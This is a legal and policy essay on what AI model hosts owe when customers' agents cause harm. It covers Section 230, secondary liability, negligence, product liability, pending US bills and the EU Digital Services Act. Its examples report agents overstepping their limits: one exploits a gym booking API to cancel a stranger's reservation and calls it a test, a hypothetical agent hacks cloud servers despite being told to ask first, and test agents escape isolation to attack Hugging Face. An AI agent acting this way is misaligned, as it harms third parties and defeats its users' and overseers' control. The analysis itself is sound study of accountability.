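# The duties of AI model hosts when third-party agents built on their models misbehave

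## Who stands between an AI model and the people its agents affect

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little human input at each step. Most companies that offer agents rent the model, request by request, from a company that runs it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *host* is any company that runs a model for others or distributes agents built on one. An *API host* runs the model on its own or rented computers and answers requests that other programs send through a channel called an application programming interface (API). A *distributor*, such as an app store, an agent directory or a model repository, offers agents or models to the public and need not run them. The *deployer* is the outside developer or business that builds an agent on a host's model and puts it to use. When an agent does damage,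 the host can often cut it off, though it did not build the agent and has usually never dealt with the person harmed. How far hosts must or should use that power is unsettled.

Most of these parties appear in a small case from Melbourne, which ABC News in Australia brought to light in August 2026. In April 2026, Andrew Bird, head of AI at the software company Affinda, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to get him places in a pilates class that was often full. OpenClaw took his instructions over WhatsApp and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's report. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce its own limits, and it reserved classes well past the normal window. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) reports that the bookings were several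 weeks past the window, while SigmaLive's version reports months.

Later, Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking API had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation went through, which moved Bird up to third, but he did not get into the class. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not, because the other member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. In messages published in Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), the agent apologised and promised to try a "dry-run approach" in future instead of a live request. Bird then had it draft a warning to the company behind the booking software.

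Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* slightly exaggerates the story by saying the agent bumped another person "from the class". Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) agrees with the fuller accounts that a stranger lost a place on a waitlist. The evidence is also thin, consisting only of Bird's word and the agent's messages, so Axios' use of "allegedly" seems right. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, quotes Bird's blog post on the episode, but Bird has since deleted it and declined to talk to the BBC. The booking company will not discuss security matters, and Anthropic did not answer ABC's request for comment.

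### One request, step by step

Bird types a message to OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own device, according to Willison (2026). OpenClaw bundles the message with its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and the conversation so far, and sends the bundle to a computer that runs Claude. The model returns text. Some of it is for Bird to read, and some may be a command in a fixed format, such as an order to cancel a certain reservation. OpenClaw executes the command from Bird's device, so the model never contacts the gym's system directly. OpenClaw then puts the gym's reply into the next bundle, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

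The API host handles the text of every step and can refuse any of them, but the gym's software receives what looks like a request from a member. It is common for an agent's request to look like a person's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found only seven whose makers publish stable identifiers that a website can check. Six of the 30 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A harmed business may not know that an agent did the damage, let alone which host to complain to.

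Bird may have bought his access from Anthropic directly. A request can also go through a cloud company that runs the developer's model on its own machines, or through a *model-access intermediary*, a service that resells or routes direct access to other companies' models. Each extra link adds a party that can refuse the request, but it can also leave the parties further up with less information. For example, a developer that sells through an intermediary may know the intermediary's account but not the customer's name.

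Commercial agents usually involve a longer chain of parties than Bird's did. Gabison and Xian (2025) describe a market in which model providers supply agent providers, who in turn supply users (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). In the case of HubSpot's Breeze, an example from the index, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies templates and tools, and a business fills in the templates and sets the agent to run on events such as a change to a customer record. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see or control what the other contributed.

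The table shows what each party can typically see and stop. It draws partly on a similar inventory in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened. The group had over 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

| Party | In the gym case | What it can see | What it can switch off |
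|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer with its own API | Anthropic | The text of requests and replies, and the paying account | A single request, or the whole account |
| Cloud reseller or model-access intermediary | None, if Bird bought directly | Its own customer, and the traffic that crosses its machines | That customer's access through it |
| Deployer | Bird, using OpenClaw's code | Instructions, tools, permissions and the log of actions | One tool, one permission or the entire agent |
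| Distributor | Whoever offered the OpenClaw download | The package, its publisher and any complaints | The listing and new downloads, seldom copies already running |
| User | Bird | His own orders and the agent's reports | The task, if the agent has a stop control, and the agent's access to his accounts |
| Affected service | The booking software company | Requests that reach it, often with no sign of an agent | The member's account, or the flaw itself |

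Bird appears in two rows because no company stood between him and Anthropic. Legal texts divide the roles differently. The European Union's AI Act defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system professionally and excludes personal use, so Bird would not be a deployer under that law. IMDA's group applies the word only to enterprises that use agents for their own purposes, and has separate names for the platforms and software firms that build the agents.

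Hosts stand out in the last column. IMDA's inventory puts the actual use of a model outside its developer's control, except that a developer serving the model through an API can cut off access. It cannot do this with an open-weight model that anyone may download. Very few companies have this power. Almost all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and apart from the companies behind those families, only Chinese developers run their own models.

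A model host's power to cut off access is less decisive than that concentration suggests. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among model providers, so an agent that loses one model may soon be running on another. Closing HubSpot's account with OpenAI to stop one misbehaving Breeze agent would also stop every well-behaved one. Finer controls exist further down the chain, but not for every agent. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four have no documented way even though they act on their own. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These figures come from public documents, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the controls. The index also selects for prominent products, so it provides little evidence about a free program that one person runs at home.

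### Misaligned agents, misuse and plain error

A *misaligned agent* takes harmful or forbidden actions that neither its deployer nor its user asked for. *Misuse* is harm that a deployer or user intended the agent to do. The difference is in what the people wanted, so the agent's actions may be the same in both cases. If Bird had told the agent to cancel the first person's reservation, the gym would have received the same request and the member would still have lost their place, but it would have been misuse.

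Like most instructions to agents, Bird's actual message specified a goal but not how to reach it. Gabison and Xian point out that it is impractical to write down every scenario in advance, and that the resulting gaps allow harmful side effects. A human assistant fills those gaps with a sense of what is off limits. Axios similarly describes the alignment problem as the challenge of getting software to respect boundaries that people take for granted.

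Misbehavior differs from a mistake due to weak capability. An agent that misreads a calendar and books Tuesday instead of Thursday was attempting something permitted and failed. One rough test is whether a more capable model, with no better sense of what is allowed, would have avoided the harm. It would have booked the right day, but an agent that exploits a security flaw to cancel a stranger's reservation would still do so if it were more capable.

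By that standard the gym agent was misaligned, but its error was also partly technical, because it described the cancellation as a test and running a test on live data is a technical blunder. Bird was not entirely blameless either. When he asked the agent about the waitlist, he already knew that it had got around the booking window, and Cyber Daily reports that this had made him suspicious. But he did not tell it to remove anybody, and he tried to reverse the cancellation at once. A user who kept making such requests after seeing how the agent met them would be starting to misuse it.

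IMDA's working group published a clearer example three months before the gym story came out. Alice tells her agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a file with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the cloud company's servers to get the file, exposing other customers' documents. Alice had told it to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as high-impact and notes that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up. It then goes ahead. Alice did not misuse the agent under any reading of her instructions. The working group warns that such written reasoning may not accurately record how a model reached its decision.

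Labels in use are looser than these definitions. The OECD incident database entry *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) classifies the gym case as harm from "AI system misuse", though the passage is marked as AI-generated and not the organisation's official view. Anyone using such entries to count cases of misuse would count Bird as a wrongdoer.

The host's remedy depends on whether the problem is misuse, misalignment or a capability error. If a customer misused the model, closing the account removes the problem, at least until the customer finds another supplier. Misalignment may originate in the model, in which case closing Bird's account leaves the same model answering everyone else. A host that made the model is also in the awkward position of judging its own product. A capability error often requires only narrower permissions, which the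 deployer can set.

### Five things that "policing" can mean

People who want hosts to police agents may mean any of five activities. *Vetting before launch* means checking who a deployer is and what its agent will do. Bird's case involved only a man with an account and a free program, with no launch or company to check, so the only useful vetting would have been of the model or of OpenClaw itself. *Watching* means inspecting the traffic for signs of trouble. The signs in this case were unusually plain because the agent described the flaw and its use of the flaw in ordinary English, but a host cannot count on agents doing so.

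*Acting on what is found* ranges from refusing one request to closing an account. Its value depends on timing. A single cancellation did all the harm, so suspending Bird an hour later would not have given the other member the place back. *Telling others* would have done some good even then, because the booking company needed to learn of the flaw and the displaced member needed to know to rejoin. Bird warned the company himself.

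The last activity, *paying for harm*, could fall to the most parties. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* that technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC that liability in Australia could reach the user, the developer of the software directing the agent, the model developer or even the operator of the vulnerable system, depending on the circumstances. A party responsible for one of the five activities is not necessarily responsible for the others. For example, a law could make a host pay for harm it had no means of seeing, much as an insurer pays, or could leave a host that watches every request owing the victims nothing.

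### A power, a right and a duty

A host's power to act is technical. Anthropic, for example, can refuse a request from Bird's agent because the request arrives at a machine that Anthropic controls or rents. A host's contractual right to act comes from its agreement with the customer, especially the *usage policy*, which sets out what its models may be used for. A legal duty to act comes from a statute or a court and binds the host whether or not the contract mentions the matter.

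Any of these can exist without the others. A host that cuts off a paying customer who has broken no term of their contract has the power to do so but not the right, and may owe that customer damages. The maker of an open-weight model may have the right under its licence to forbid hacking but no technical means of stopping it. A host with both the power and the right may allow an intrusion without breaking any promise to the gym's members, because they have no contract with it. IMDA's paper states the general rule, which lawyers call privity, that ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

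IMDA's group was divided on the harder question of whether the power alone can create a duty. Applying Singapore's law of negligence to the Alice example, members generally agreed that the cloud company's loss was foreseeable. They were less sure about *proximity*, the closeness the law requires between two parties before one owes the other a duty of care. The firm that built Alice's agent might be best placed to prevent the break-in and still owe the cloud company no such duty, because a duty on those facts would extend to the world at large. But some members argued that control itself brings an actor closer to potential victims, because whoever decides where, when and how an agent operates ought to have those people in mind. On that view, a host's duties would grow with each new control it built.

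## When American law makes a host answer for a customer's agent

No federal statute sets out what a host owes to people whom a customer's agent harms. If the gym had been in California rather than Melbourne, and the member who lost first place on the waitlist had wanted to sue Anthropic, the member's lawyer would have had to borrow from rules made for publishers, accomplices, careless people and makers of defective goods. Few precedents apply any of these rules to agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). He considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

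### Section 230 and the problem of authorship

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason Americans rarely win suits against websites over what users post. To use it, a defendant must show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information came from "another information content provider". The defense does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property or sex trafficking.

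Anthropic clearly provides an online service. But the member's complaint would be about a cancelled reservation, and Anthropic would have to argue that sending a cancellation command is a kind of publishing. Authorship is a bigger obstacle, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a content provider. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, considers who the content provider would be when a model invents a claim about a public figure. The user started the exchange but did not write the output. The developer built the model but did not produce the particular response, and the model is not a legal person.

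In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website loses Section 230 immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Bird asked whether the agent could move him up the list, and Claude came up with the idea of cancelling a stranger's booking, so Anthropic would struggle to present Bird as the sole author. A host has a much better claim to immunity when a user dictates a libellous email for an agent to send word for word, because the user has supplied everything unlawful about it. Section 230 therefore probably protects hosts more against claims over misuse than against claims over misalignment.

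We can only say "probably" because hosts have avoided testing the question in court. In April 2026, Tran found no case about AI-generated text in which anyone had seriously raised Section 230. When ChatGPT falsely connected the radio host Mark Walters with embezzlement, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law instead, arguing in part that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. Tran thinks companies avoid Section 230 because invoking it risks a ruling that AI output is not speech at all, and they would then lose their First Amendment defence too. This is a guess about litigation strategy, but it fits OpenAI's conduct.

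Section 230 also protects a service that restricts access, in good faith, to material it considers objectionable. A host might rely on this protection if a customer sues over being cut off. But the text refers to "material", and it is unclear whether switching off an agent's model counts as restricting access to material. Section 230 does not require a host to restrict anything.

### Helping a customer do wrong

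*Secondary liability* is legal responsibility for helping or enabling a wrong that someone else commits. A host can be liable in this way only if it helped a wrongdoer, and when an agent is misaligned there may not be one. Bird did not want anyone's reservation cancelled, and the agent is not a person who can commit a legal wrong. The claim could therefore fail regardless of what Anthropic knew.

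Suppose instead that Bird had ordered the cancellation. The leading case on aiding and abetting is then *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 on behalf of Islamic State, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State recruited on their platforms and did too little to remove it. Under the test that the Supreme Court applied, a claimant must show three things:

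- Somebody committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
- The defendant was generally aware, when it gave its help, that it was playing a part in wrongdoing.
- The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

The more substantial the help, the less a claimant needs to prove about the defendant's state of mind, and vice versa.

The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They had dealt with Islamic State at arm's length, as they did with everyone else, and the relatives complained mostly that the companies had failed to act. The Court noted that the relatives had identified no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers after discovering illicit use. It left open whether such a duty might exist in another setting, or whether a company might be liable for more active and unusual help.

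Anthropic's help to Bird would look substantial by this standard, since Claude found the flaw and wrote the command. But Anthropic's knowledge would look limited, because it knows that some customers misuse its models, but nobody there may have known that Bird was doing so. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what its automated filter has flagged if no employee has read the flag.

The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had a great deal of specific knowledge because Sony and other music companies had sent it notices identifying subscribers' connections used for illegal downloads. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices in two years and terminated 32 subscribers for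 infringement. That is about one termination per 5,100 notices, though many notices may concern the same subscriber. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, which means helping others infringe copyright. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, required proof that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, and recognised only two ways to prove it. A provider may have *induced* infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by marketing its software to users of Napster, a program known for piracy. Or it may have supplied a service *tailored* to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Cox did neither, because internet access has many lawful uses and Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings and suspending accounts. Continuing to serve particular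 customers it knew had infringed was not enough to make it liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to limiting the law to two routes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), she would have left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting. In 1998 Congress created a *safe harbour*, a rule that frees intermediaries from liability if they meet stated conditions, including a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. Sotomayor worried that providers with no realistic prospect of liability would have little reason to keep such a policy. The majority replied that a safe harbour is only a defence and cannot create liability. A safe harbour offered to hosts in return for policing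 agents would likewise be worth little unless the hosts were otherwise at risk of liability.

It is debatable how far *Cox* protects a model host, because the decision interprets copyright law and a state court hearing a negligence claim need not follow it. The Congressional Research Service still expects the decision to make suits against AI companies over users' infringement harder to win. Like an internet connection, a general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so a host that does not advertise hacking should not be liable under either of the majority's two routes. The same reasoning would not protect someone who sold a model trained to break into websites for that purpose.

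An API host can also read and refuse each request, whereas Cox could not directly control what subscribers did with their connections, and a whole household might share one IP address. That control doesn't matter under the majority's test, but it does for *vicarious liability*, a separate copyright doctrine that applies to a defendant that has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. API hosts commonly charge by the amount of text processed, so an agent that keeps infringing brings in more money than one that stops. A court might still ask whether the infringement attracted the customer, but a copyright owner would have a better argument for direct profit than Sony had against Cox.

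The biggest difference is that Cox only carried data, whereas Claude wrote the command. Morrison Foerster points out that the ruling does not directly affect liability for one's own wrongs (direct liability). A victim of a misaligned agent would do better to argue that the host was careless, or that its model was defective, than to look for a wrongdoer whom the host helped.

### Negligence and negligent entrustment

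A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and a loss that the law compensates. American courts generally accept that people must take reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. They are much more reluctant to require one person to control another unless the two have a special relationship, such as that between a parent and a young child. A lot therefore depends on how the member's lawyer frames the case. Arguing that Anthropic failed to control Bird would be a weak start. Misalignment lets the lawyer argue instead that Anthropic ran a model that was prone to break into booking systems, which at least describes Anthropic's own conduct.

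The type of loss is a problem under either description, because courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm to strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. A lost place in a pilates class is hardly even a financial loss. The booking company's costs would be easier to count, but they too are financial. This problem would not arise if an agent made a hospital's equipment fail.

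A well-known formula for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. For one waitlist, P × L is tiny. A host's precaution covers every customer at once, however, so the sensible comparison is between the total cost of a safeguard and the total harm that it would prevent. The cost has to include legitimate requests that the safeguard would refuse by mistake, for instance from a security tester with permission to attack the system.

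Foreseeability is becoming easier to prove. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the technology lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it did not know they might. Kajunju was talking about the knowledge that criminal law requires. The argument is contestable there, because knowing that something may happen again differs from knowing that it is happening. It works better in negligence, where the question is only what a reasonable company would have expected.

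*Negligent entrustment* is a narrower claim, and the usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Under the traditional rule, a person is liable for the resulting physical harm if they supply an object to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The claim does not fit Bird's case, because there is no sign that Anthropic had reason to distrust him. It would fit rather well if a deployer's agents had already broken into two companies and both had complained about the deployer. Knowledge of a particular bad customer is central to this claim, although it did not make Cox liable. A court would also have to accept that giving access to a model over the internet resembles handing over an object, and the victim would need a physical injury.

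The Institute for Law & AI told senators in an earlier statement that existing law would not do enough to deter criminals from deliberate abuse. It also warned that courts, which consider only the case in front of them, may respond slowly.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect injured a person or damaged other property. The European Union has classified software as a product by statute, but American courts are still deciding the question case by case.

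*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most important of these cases for hosts, because it involved a supplier further up the chain. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that she distinguished design defects from expressive content. She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech.

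Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and Conway held that this was enough for a claim against Google as the maker of a component. She also let an aiding and abetting claim proceed, based on allegations that Google knew of the dangers. In a ruling of this kind, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Tran therefore goes too far in writing that the court resolved the question "cleanly as a design defect". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed.

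A component supplier is traditionally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a larger product and doing so made that product defective. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic helped fit Claude into OpenClaw, so the member would have to show that Claude itself was defective. One way would be to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that asks before cancelling anything that belongs to someone else. OpenAI's liability for HubSpot's Breeze would depend on how closely its engineers had worked with HubSpot's. This gives hosts a reason not to help customers build safer agents, because the more they help, the closer they come to taking a substantial part in the design.

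The gym member would probably lose a product liability claim anyway, because there was no injury to person or property. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would expressly treat AI as a product. States differ on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Some proposals would make them jointly liable, and others offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

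### Prosecutors, regulators and the excuse of autonomy

Many wrongs by agents are too small for anyone to sue over, so enforcement falls to public authorities. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, is the obvious law to apply when an agent hacks. Interest in it grew after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. The case for blaming OpenAI was unusually simple because the agents were its own, not a customer's.

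Even so, the statute may not apply. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under current law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would make them read something like a confession. The legal difficulty is that OpenAI's employees did not carry out the intrusion. The case would be harder still with a customer's agent, since neither the company nor the customer may have wanted the intrusion.

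Victims can also sue under the hacking law, but usually only for losses of at least $5,000, and never for negligent software design. In the gym case, the parties would also dispute whether the access was unauthorised, because the booking system had no check for the agent to get past. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would land a person in court, yet nobody would be responsible under current law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

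The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so this test suits misbehaviour that a widely used model repeats. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm named this FTC power, along with state tort law, as a basis for holding AI companies to account.

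The FTC tried something similar and then changed its mind. In September 2024 it charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, with giving customers the means to deceive. One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews full of specific details that the user had not supplied, and some subscribers had generated thousands of them. The commission based its case on the reviews the tool generated rather than on proof that customers had posted them. In December 2024 its final order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

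A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation in AI. Hosts therefore cannot treat the Rytr order as a guide to their duties, although a later commission could return to the theory. Rytr was also an easier target than an API host because it offered a specific tool for the questionable purpose, or, in the language of *Cox*, a tailored service.

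Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic developed Claude and Bird used it, so neither could raise that defence in a California court. Either could still dispute that its conduct caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, including the company that left its booking system open. AB 316 creates no duty of care and no new right to sue. It also may not cover a distributor that lists agents but does not develop, modify or use them.

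### The contest over new law

The federal government wants fewer state rules on AI, and it recently said it also wants AI companies to be liable for harm. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, but leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

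Read literally, that shield covers misuse but not misalignment. If Bird did nothing unlawful, the shield would not protect Anthropic, because no third party broke the law. A developer would no doubt reply that the deployer was careless to give the agent so much freedom. Tran expects such disputes to discourage states from passing broad laws. California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis would probably survive, because compliance depends only on whether the company has one. A duty to monitor continuously, or to adapt safeguards as usage changes, would be easier to attack as punishment for what users did. Any law requiring hosts to monitor customers' agents would be open to the same attack.

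By autumn the administration's emphasis had changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy "any and all harm". That wording is broad enough to cover incidents involving a customer's agent. But the task force did not specify the consequences it threatened. At the September hearing, Ohm had said that no current law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or when hostile actors exploit them.

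In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a "duty of care" for AI developers. The duty that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* is narrower than the duty in ordinary negligence law. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, but the reported terms would not help the gym member. The bill would also override state AI laws, which might remove state law that could help the member.

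The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, is similar. It would require large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Whether AB 316 is such a law would be debatable, because it applies to users as well as developers.

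Other proposals would impose liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the bill's terms. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than the "reckless design" Hawley described when he announced his plans.

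Bird would presumably be the operator of his agent, and he would have a good defence because he did not know it would cancel anyone's booking. The developer is harder to identify. 葉 refers to developers of agents, which suggests the people behind OpenClaw, whereas Stanciuc says the bill concerns limits on the hacking skills of developers' *models*, which suggests Anthropic. If the enacted definition covered only the finished agent, the bill would not apply to most API hosts. If it covered the model, the dispute would mainly be about which safeguards are reasonable, because a leading AI company could hardly deny knowing that its models can hack.

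Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, published as a discussion draft on 7 October, is stricter. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. A displaced gym member is such a third party. The draft covers developers and harm caused by "their agents", so it raises the same question of whether an agent that Bird runs, on a program that strangers wrote, counts as Anthropic's.

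An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals with this more directly. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 as *S. 2937*, and it treats AI systems as products. According to the National Law Review, it covers AI components inside larger systems, which would include Claude as part of OpenClaw. It would also rule out arguments for immunity under Section 230. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer would be strictly liable for a defective product even if it had taken "all possible care", unless somebody had substantially modified the system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI product for personal or commercial purposes, so Bird would count as one, though he would not in Europe. Anthropic's best argument might be that connecting Claude to a program with control of Bird's accounts was a substantial modification. If courts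 accepted that, the exception would cover most agents built on rented models.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would instead give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. It would also phase out Section 230, PYMNTS reports. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051, is mainly about competition and would give agents access to online platforms. Agents would owe their user a duty of loyalty, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). That duty would not have protected the other people on the waitlist, because the gym agent, if anything, put Bird's interests too far ahead of theirs.

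None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and several were not yet formal bills. The CLAIM Act and Blackburn's proposal were discussion drafts. Accounts differ on the status of the Hawley–Murphy bill. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says that they had introduced it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

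## What European and Chinese law require a host to do

The European Union has legislated far more than the United States, but has no law specifically for hosts of agents. A host has to work out how separate laws on online intermediaries, AI and defective products apply to it. China's rules on generative AI are shorter and explicitly mention API services.

### The Digital Services Act's bargain

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, defines a hosting service as one that stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a customer. Under Article 6, such a service is not liable for what it stores as long as it does not actually know of illegal activity or content. To be protected from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of either, it keeps its protection only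 if it quickly removes the material or disables access.

Article 8 forbids authorities from requiring *general monitoring*, which means watching all customers' activity for wrongdoing rather than acting on a specific report. A host may still choose to search for illegal content, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection merely for doing so diligently and in good faith. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the head of the law, treats a host's own investigations as a possible source of actual knowledge, so a host that searches must act on what it finds. Knowing only that some customers break the law does not count as actual knowledge.

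National law decides whether a host would be liable without the exemption, and a court can order even an exempt host to stop or prevent an infringement. A host also loses the exemption if the customer acts under its authority or control, or if the host deliberately collaborates in something illegal. Knowing about particular customers' infringements did not make Cox liable in the United States, but a European hosting service that failed to act on equally specific notices would lose the exemption.

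### Notices and reasons

Article 16 obliges every hosting service to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The service must make it easy to submit a notice with four elements:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact electronic location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address, except in some child abuse cases
- a statement that the sender believes the notice to be accurate and complete

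The service must confirm receipt of a notice, decide without bias or undue delay, and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days. A notice gives the service actual knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

This procedure suits a defamatory web page much better than an agent's action. Suppose the gym had been in Munich, and the booking company had worked out that Claude was behind the cancellation. The cancellation has no web address, so the company could instead supply a time and a member's account number, and Anthropic would have to search its customers' traffic for a match. Anthropic also probably couldn't tell at a glance that the act was illegal because, as under the American hacking law, it is debatable whether the access was unauthorised.

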